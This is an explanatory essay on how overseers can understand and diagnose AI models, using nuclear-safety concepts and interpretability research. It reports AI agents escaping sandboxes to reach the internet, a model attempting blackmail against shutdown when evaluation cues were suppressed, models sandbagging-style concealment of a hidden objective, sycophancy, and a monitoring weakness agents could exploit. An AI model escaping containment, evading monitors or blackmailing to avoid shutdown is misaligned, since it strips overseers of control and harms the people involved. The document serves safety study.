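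In mid-August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a split between Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies stopped part of their work and continued the rest.

OpenAI paused again after September 20, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days.

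### What counts as a safe state for a model

A paused training run is in some ways a better safe state than a shut-down reactor, because the model is a file of numbers that needs no cooling. A company can leave it alone for as long as the cost and delay are acceptable.

But stopping a model does not undo what it has done elsewhere. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A rollback also helps only if the developer knows roughly when the problem began and has a sound version from before then. Anthropic could tell when the notes to "the reviewer" began, but if nobody can tell when a flaw began, every saved version may have it.

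The developer also has to stop the model in time. In August OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is the closest to a symptom-based procedure in the companies' accounts, because staff are expected to act on the alert without knowing its cause.

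The September incident looks like the kind of case the rule was for, but nobody stopped the run promptly. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had the information it needed but no dependable procedure for stopping the run in response.

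### Which functions the companies watch

OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's new classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect, blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment and ends the task if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. Most of these measures correspond to containment in nuclear safety.

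Nobody has derived a complete list of safety functions for AI the way engineers derived the six reactor functions from the barriers around the fuel. A model can do harm through channels it has permission to use, for example by writing faulty code that people then install, and the containment function would still be satisfied.

The indicators are also less dependable than a reactor's gauges. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, among other things, and training can change how that reasoning relates to what the model does. Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself. It tries hard to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning.

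People misread the indicators too. Some reviewers at Anthropic dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's monitoring process sometimes took an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, when it had. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misbehavior this severe.

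### Restarting without a full explanation

Before they restarted, both companies dealt with the route by which a model had got out, which was a fault in equipment that people had built and could inspect. Neither company waited for a complete answer to the harder question of why the model had taken that route.

Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests by August 31, while it was still investigating whether the models had recognized that they were on the real internet and had disregarded the signs. Its two provisional explanations were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

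OpenAI restarted its large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It also wanted more evidence of good behavior, some of which appears in its *Path to Astra* (2026). One test, based on the July incident, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. This is useful evidence about a failure OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new ones. Less than three weeks later, the September agent got out by a different route.

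After that incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own defenses again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the result. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on October 1.

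The developer did not resume training the model that had caused the pause, although the training had already penalized the behavior correctly. When a penalty does not prevent a behavior, this suggests that the developer does not fully understand the model. Abandoning the model allowed the developer to act without a better understanding of it.

Restarting a system on partial knowledge is not unusual. Qantas grounded its A380s after flight 32 and began flying them again about three weeks later, long before the final report, but by then engineers knew which part of the engine to inspect. American nuclear plants also have to review why a reactor shut down before starting it up again, and the restart decision is separate from the emergency procedures. The AI companies had a comparable account of their networks, but not of their models.

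Outside reviewers can check some of the repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

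## Can overseers of AI have a functional model of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic could close the routes by which their models had got out, but to explain why a model had taken such a route, they would have needed to understand the model itself. Plant operators can get that kind of understanding from the plant's designers. Nobody designed the inner workings of a trained AI model, so its overseers have to get it some other way, which may not be possible.

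### What overseers have to understand

Overseers have different jobs, which call for different kinds of understanding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives hospital examples. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is overseeing the system in real time. A system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many patients and may eventually retrain the system. A compliance officer can use patient reports to order retraining. Gaube and colleagues hold that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize when they should and have the means to do it.

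Researchers call the first of these conditions **epistemic access**. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from Sterz and colleagues and explains it as having sufficient knowledge of the system and understanding the consequences of one's interventions. This definition covers one of the four abilities a functional model must give its holder, foreseeing the effect of an intervention. It does not specify how much knowledge is sufficient for the other three.

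Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must build these systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers can properly understand their relevant capacities and limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance." Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, guard against over-relying on it, override it, and stop the system safely.

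These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not require overseers to know how a system works inside. A provider could explain the system's limitations with a list, such as poor performance on blurred images. Such a list helps with anticipated failures but less with "unexpected performance", because an overseer then needs some idea of what to expect in situations the list does not cover.

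### A language model, level by level

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Many layers of computation process a long list of numbers for each token. Parts called attention heads move information between tokens, and groups of artificial neurons transform it. What each part does depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

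Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy can describe such a model, although the fit is loose in the middle:

| Level | Heated tank | Language model | What people know about the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | Supply enough water at 40 °C | Help users within limits set by the developer | Written down, but open to interpretation |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Flow of information from the text so far to the next token | The possible routes, but no balance that fails when the answer is bad |
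| Generalized function | Heating, storing, supplying | Learned functions, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request | A small part, which researchers found after training |
| Physical function | Pump, valves, heater | Layers, attention heads, neurons and weights | Every number, but seldom what it is for |
| Physical form | Size, position and condition of the equipment | Files, chips and data centers | Nearly everything |

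At the bottom of the hierarchy, a developer has more complete information about a model than operators have about any plant, because the developer can read every weight and record every intermediate number. A hospital that buys access to the model usually sees only its inputs and outputs. Even with full access, the numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically performs several seemingly unrelated functions.

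At the top, developers publish what they want from a model, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. These purposes are much vaguer than a target of 40 °C, and developers train for them only indirectly, by rewarding whatever a scoring method can measure. The model that added disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty scored well without achieving the purpose behind it.

A language model differs most from a plant at the level of abstract function. It obeys some strict constraints. For example, the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens always add up to 1, and information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. But these constraints also hold when the answer is false or dangerous, so checking them doesn't reveal the failures that matter to an overseer. A leak upsets a tank's mass balance, but a language model may do every multiplication correctly and still invent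 a legal case.

### Why overseers cannot calculate a residual

Rasmussen noted that the principles by which the parts of a man-made system work together come from the system's purpose. The engineer who chose a tank's heater can therefore say how much power it should draw at a given flow.

Developers of a language model choose only its architecture, training data and scoring method. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the score, and nobody decides which weights will recall facts and which will refuse requests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore compares the study of these models to biology, where evolution, also a simple process, has produced intricate mechanisms that nobody planned.

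Biologists have no designer's records, but they can learn what is normal by measuring many healthy individuals, as doctors have done with heart rate. An overseer has no population of healthy models of the same kind, because copies of a model are identical and will share any flaw. The overseer could measure the model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts and flag anything unusual, but an unusual prompt can cause unusual activity even when nothing is wrong. For example, a model writing a thriller will presumably represent deception more strongly than one writing a recipe.

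Sometimes the task itself provides a constraint that an overseer can check without any knowledge of the model. If a model prepares a company's accounts, debits must equal credits. If it writes a program, the program must pass its tests. If it writes a radiology report, a radiologist can compare the report with the scan. These checks work like residuals on the output, but they do not show why the model failed, and many tasks have no such check. An output can also pass when the model reached the right answer in an unacceptable way, for example by breaking into the computer where the answer is stored.

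### Predicting a model from its goals and character

Rasmussen drew a version of the hierarchy for human beings, with anatomy at the bottom, then physiology and psychology, and values and intentions at the top. He observed that in ordinary working life we predict what colleagues will do from their motives, their general abilities and accepted practice. We almost never reason up from physiology, because people are too complex and flexible. He also saw people increasingly using such intentional models for information and control systems as these grew more complex.

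An intentional model suits a chatbot well. An overseer who knows that Claude is supposed to be honest can predict its answer to a question nobody has asked before, without access to its weights. The overseer can also compare Claude's behavior with that standard, and so recognize a lie as a fault even if nobody had listed that particular lie in advance.

But the accuracy of a description of character depends on the behavior it is based on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a company's email assistant, reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. If those runs were a fair sample, an overseer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.7%.

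In 71% of the runs, the model's written reasoning stated that the scenario was a test, so the runs were not a fair sample of what it would do in a real company. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of words such as "fake," "fictional" and "simulation," such statements appeared in 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%.

The suppression may have disturbed more than the model's recognition of the test. In the large majority of runs, the model still declined, often on ethical grounds. So the description of Claude as a principled assistant predicted its behavior fairly well, but it failed in a minority of cases that would matter a great deal to the executive.

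Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that a model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths.

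An intentional model is weakest at locating causes. "It wanted to finish the task" may accurately describe a language model's behavior, but a developer cannot learn from it what to repair. Intentional models work better for people partly because we have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, which gives us good grounds for guessing their motives. Overseers have much less reason to assume that a language model's behavior is coherent in the same way.

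### Predicting a model from its training

An overseer could also try to understand a model from the data and rewards that shaped it. A model's learned habits, like an operator's rules, have generally survived because they worked before. If a model behaves strangely, the overseer can ask which rewarded behavior might have led to it.

Training history provides something close to a reference for normal working, which is an earlier version of the same model. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model that other researchers had deliberately led astray:

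1. an ordinary version
2. a version trained on invented documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks
3. a version then rewarded on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat
4. a version that had also gone through safety training

Researchers gave each version of the model 40 ordinary programming requests and looked for internal signs of words such as "fake," "trick" and "secretly" as it began to answer. The ordinary version had essentially none. The signs were already substantial after training on the documents, before any reward for cheating. They grew stronger with the rewards and weakened, without disappearing, after the safety training. From this comparison alone, a developer could tell at which stage the problem began and which version to return to.

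Comparing a system with its earlier versions requires saved copies and good training records, which the overseers of a purchased system seldom have. An earlier version also can't serve as a standard of correctness, because it may contain the same flaw or others. Even if overseers know how the system was trained, they may not know what mechanism the training produced.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this in a model that its developers had trained to please a flawed scoring program, which favored chocolate in recipes, among other things. When asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate." The answer came mainly from a direct habit that linked recipes of any kind to chocolate, although the model's history suggests that it was trying to please the scorer. The model's internal representations of the scorer's biases contributed only weakly, but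 suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables." Both routes therefore mattered, and the training records alone could not have revealed how they combined.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing middle of the hierarchy by examining the network's internal computation. One method, which Anthropic calls circuit tracing, works as follows:

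1. *Build a substitute.* The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons, using parts that are easier to interpret. These parts are called features. Many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, the substitute had 30 million features.
2. *Run one prompt.* They record which features are active. The substitute does not imitate the attention heads, so they copy the original model's attention for that prompt. They also add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original.
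3. *Draw a graph.* They calculate which features strengthen or weaken which others, and remove the connections that hardly affect the answer.
4. *Test the graph on the original model.* They suppress or exchange features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this with the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is," which the model completes with "Austin." The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin." It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento."

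This test is convincing because a wrong account of the model's steps would be unlikely to predict that particular city. At least for this sentence, the researchers meet two of the requirements for a functional model, since they can locate the step responsible for the answer and predict what changing it will do.

The correction in step 2 resembles a residual, but it measures how much the explanation leaves out. A large correction would be a reason to distrust the graph, but it would not indicate whether the model was working properly.

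The method falls well short as a tool for overseers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The examples they published are a biased sample of their successes. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it explains an answer already given and does not predict the next one. The researchers usually need one to two hours to form a clear overall picture, and more time to test it. That is too slow for OpenAI's 30-minute rule on security alerts, and an agent may have taken thousands of steps by then.

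Lindsey and colleagues think their current method would very likely miss important computation, and that if it found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the mathematics and tests the method on an 18-layer model. Anthropic has also released the tools for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so outsiders can now check such graphs.

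### Reading the words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues used a method that takes less work and applies to any prompt. The method, which they call the Jacobian lens, estimates what a set of the model's internal numbers would, on average, lead it to say at some point. In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how each output changes with each input.

Let *h* be the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at a given layer. The researchers change *h* very slightly at layer ℓ and token *t*, and measure how the final layer changes at that token and every later one, *t′*. They average the result over tokens and over a thousand sample texts:

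J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying any new *h* from that layer by J(ℓ) estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. Averaging removes the peculiarities of any single text, so the list shows what *h* generally disposes the model to say.

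In one demonstration, the model was told to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly," the list contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the text.

This method captures at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer, but that part strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part the method captures, typically 6–7%, and the rest. They then tried to make the model name a different concept, such as one sport in place of another. Changing only the captured part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed the rest by an equal amount.

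With this small part suppressed, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. But when the suppression was heavy, its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that needed several silent steps. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish.

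This division resembles the one between knowledge-based and skill-based behavior, since the lens seems to capture deliberate steps and miss practiced ones. The resemblance is worrying for overseers because, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, a harmful behavior might become automatic and stop appearing in the list if training reinforced it often enough. The researchers also cannot predict which computations will appear there.

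### Do the explanations hold for new inputs?

An explanation that fits a model's past behavior may fail on the next prompt, just as an operator's rule can fail on a new fault. Useful tests therefore check the explanation on inputs that weren't used to produce it.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that had learned to please a flawed scorer. They gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the scorer's biases, and questions about itself. The tokens "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 in all three categories, but never in an otherwise similar model without the hidden aim. An older method of reading internal activity found neither token. The lens's result is impressive because the answer to 17 times 23 would give a reader no sign of the hidden aim.

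But the researchers already knew the aim, so they knew which words to count. In the experiment with the four versions, they also searched for a fixed vocabulary of deception. This is closer to a decision table than to a residual, because it finds the kinds of fault someone has thought to list. An overseer could read the whole list of words and notice something odd, but would have to do this across many layers and tokens, and some lists make no sense. The signs of deception also appeared only on programming requests, so a check on other topics would have found nothing.

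A further experiment tested whether teaching a model what to say when interrupted also changes its behavior without interruptions, as it should if silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech. The researchers took partial transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on thoughtful, principled replies. They then tested it without any such question.

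| Measure, from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest) | Before training | After training | After training, with the new representations suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting an invented software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following a hidden instruction to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The model became more honest, as predicted. Suppressing the ethical concepts that training had added removed most of the gain on the first measure and about half on the second. The rest of the second gain must have come through something that the researchers' list of ethical words, or the lens, did not include. These results are the best evidence here that people with a partial understanding of a model can predict the effect of an intervention.

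Other tests have gone worse for interpretability. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind examined an earlier method of splitting a model's activity into features. They used it to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen concept, did better on the new kinds. But a probe finds only what its makers have chosen to look for, so this result does not help with failures that nobody has foreseen.

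According to the introduction to the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings from the work on the lens on a model with public weights. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* was convinced that the lens had found something significant, but cautioned that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known.

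### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had raised this worry about a different kind of system in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip with 3,510 transistors. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against how it actually works. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behavior".

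In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any of the others stopped only some of the games. Each of these helps with some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game needed and another did not, but a careless researcher might conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

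Other methods also found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but did not reveal how the chip processes information. In Rasmussen's terms, Jonas and Kording had perfect data about physical function but could not infer the levels above it.

Jonas and Kording accepted the most obvious reply to their own argument, that a brain is not a microprocessor. A neural network isn't one either. The chip runs whatever program it receives, so no transistor is specific to a game. But a language model stores much of what it has learned in its weights, so some of its features may really be about a particular subject, such as Texas.

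Interpretability researchers have also argued that their task is easier than neuroscience. Chris Olah pointed out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that researchers studying artificial networks can record every neuron, see every connection and repeat an experiment exactly. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to the simulated chip, so access alone cannot be enough to understand a system.

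A stronger reply is that interpretability experiments have become more demanding. Disabling a part shows only that something depends on it. Replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and getting "Sacramento" tests a specific claim about what the part does, which disabling transistors never did. This reply applies only where such a test has succeeded, which is still a minority of the prompts that researchers try.

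### How much understanding to aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and that it would be unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work. A model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so he wants evidence that does not depend on behavior. He compares what he wants to a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and hopes that by 2027 interpretability will reliably detect most problems in models.

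The blackmail test supports his concern, because behavior alone was misleading. The experiments so far offer less support for his timetable. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues were still unwilling to claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers are studying AI models at the wrong level. A large model can occupy terabytes, and nobody should expect to compress that into an explanation a person could grasp. Meteorologists do not predict storms by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not start from single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study the larger patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and learn to measure and control those patterns. They also point out that many years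 of work on mechanisms have produced few practical tools.

Their argument fits Rasmussen's observation that we understand colleagues without knowing their physiology. But Rasmussen also held that explaining a malfunction means working upward from physical causes. An overseer could use a pattern that corresponds to honesty to detect a lie, but might not learn what produced it. The disagreement also depends on how much of a model an overseer needs to understand. If deliberate reasoning uses only a small part of the internal activity, as the lens suggests, a useful explanation could be much smaller than the model, but explaining that part will not be enough if dangerous behavior can become automatic.

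Nanda takes a more limited position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that no current approach, whether it studies a model's behavior or its internals, is likely to establish with high confidence that an advanced model is safe. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers cannot tell how much they have missed. He still considers them worth having as one safeguard among several, because they may catch problems that other methods overlook.

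The value of such a safeguard depends on which problems it misses. Suppose behavioral tests miss one dangerous model in five and an internal check misses half. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous model in ten gets past both. If the internal check misses every dangerous model that the behavioral tests miss, it adds nothing.

The blackmail test gives a little evidence that the misses differ. Claude never attempted blackmail in the 180 normal runs, but the lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" while the model was still reading the emails. This would have given an overseer a reason to look further, but it would not have established that the model intended blackmail, since a careful human reader of the same emails would probably think of blackmail too.

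## How unforeseen AI failures have been diagnosed

People who investigate real AI failures mostly reason from things they understand better than the model's internals, such as the software around the model, its training history, or the reasoning it writes down. They seldom start by looking inside the model. Several published accounts are detailed enough to compare what first showed the failure, which tests missed it, what the investigators reasoned from, how long they took, and whether they confirmed their explanation by changing something and getting the result it predicted. Companies wrote some of these accounts about their own products, so they knew the details but also chose which ones to publish.

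### A chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released over Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

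The update had generally done well in OpenAI's usual automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for the model discourage it. This kind of failure was therefore foreseeable, but no pre-release test measured it. The decision to release also resembles Reason's strong-but-wrong rule. Good scores and satisfied users are normally sound reasons to release a model. The testers' unease was a countersign, but it was easy to discount because it came without a number or a diagnosis.

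OpenAI explained the failure by reasoning from how it had trained the model. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers receive scores from several sources, and the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably also made the model more sycophantic.

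OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement of April 29 quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). By May 2 it thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data, although each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Going back to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. It does not show which change was responsible or whether it took several. OpenAI could find out by training a version of the model with each combination of the changes. For the three changes it names, that would mean eight versions, counting the one with none of them. OpenAI reports no such test and calls its account an "early assessment."

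### Three faults behind one complaint

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company attributes the problems to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the model:

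- *Wrong servers.* From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Anyone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again.
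- *Stray characters.* On August 25, a faulty setting on some servers caused the model to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- *Missing tokens.* In late August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and a trial release to a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, much as an automatic controller can hide a leak by topping up the tank. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault affected platforms differently, so some users had trouble while others saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not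 immediately connect them with that day's change because it was routine.

The engineers had an advantage over people who study a model's internal computation, since they knew what each piece of software was supposed to do. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random from the likeliest ones. In the case of the missing tokens, the software found the likeliest ones by an approximate method to save time. That method could safely make small errors about unlikely tokens, but it was never supposed to lose the likeliest one. If the model gives the correct token, "Paris," a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "the" 4%, and the method loses "Paris," the software will pick "Lyon" 60% of the time.

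This is a constraint in Rasmussen's sense because it should hold for every prompt. An engineer can check it by comparing the approximate method's result with an exact calculation, without understanding why the model favored "Paris."

Even with this advantage, the engineers made a mistake. In December 2024 they had found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token and had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could disagree about which token was most likely. In August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the bug in the approximate method. They had explained the first fault correctly but assumed it was the only one, as Davis's troubleshooting program does at first.

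The remaining bug was hard to catch because it appeared only with certain settings, and its behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it and even with whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced it. The same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which showed that the fault was in the software for the specialized chips. Anthropic switched to the exact method.

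Anthropic confirmed this bug only on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there too, as a precaution. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes and dealt with each. It monitored for further problems for five days before closing the incident.

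### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it (training it further) on 6,000 requests for help with code. The answers in the training data contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

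They also narrowed down the cause by changing the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, describes two of their controls. Training on secure code did not produce the broad change, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the model seemed to learn something from the apparent purpose of the answers.

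About four months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed a mechanism. The authors work at OpenAI, and so could examine GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features, and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They gave both versions the same 44 questions and measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had changed.
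2. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They strengthened each one in the original model and looked for malicious answers. They kept the ten that had the strongest effect without making the model incoherent, and checked that weakening these in the fine-tuned models reduced the malicious answers.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

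The most powerful feature responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona." Several of the others were related to sarcasm. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because this is an easy way to match the data. These characters have other bad habits, which then appear on unrelated topics. The explanation also fits Betley's control, since showing insecure code to a class does not suggest a bad character.

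Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. Because a reward is only a number and can hardly teach a model a whole character, they suspect that training draws on something the model already contains. Some of the rewarded models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

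This is the best-confirmed explanation of the failures considered here, because the investigators could increase the misbehavior in a sound model and reduce it in a misaligned one by changing the same feature. The feature also gave an early warning. It was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

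The explanation is still incomplete. Different training data led to different mixtures of misbehavior, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues also point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the misbehavior, had questions that reliably produced it, and were comparing two versions of a model a short period of training apart.

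Wang and colleagues tried part of the method without that knowledge. When they compared the two versions only on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 features that had increased most, and a person reading the list might have noticed them. But the researchers do not know how well they could identify which features cause harm without questions that bring out the harm.

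Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation on four other models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. This match is weaker evidence than the steering experiments, but it fits the claim that the characters come from a model's first stage of training.

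### Searching for a fault that somebody planted

In all these cases people noticed the misbehavior first and then looked for its cause. Researchers have also tested whether investigators can find a problem without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model, and three found the objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

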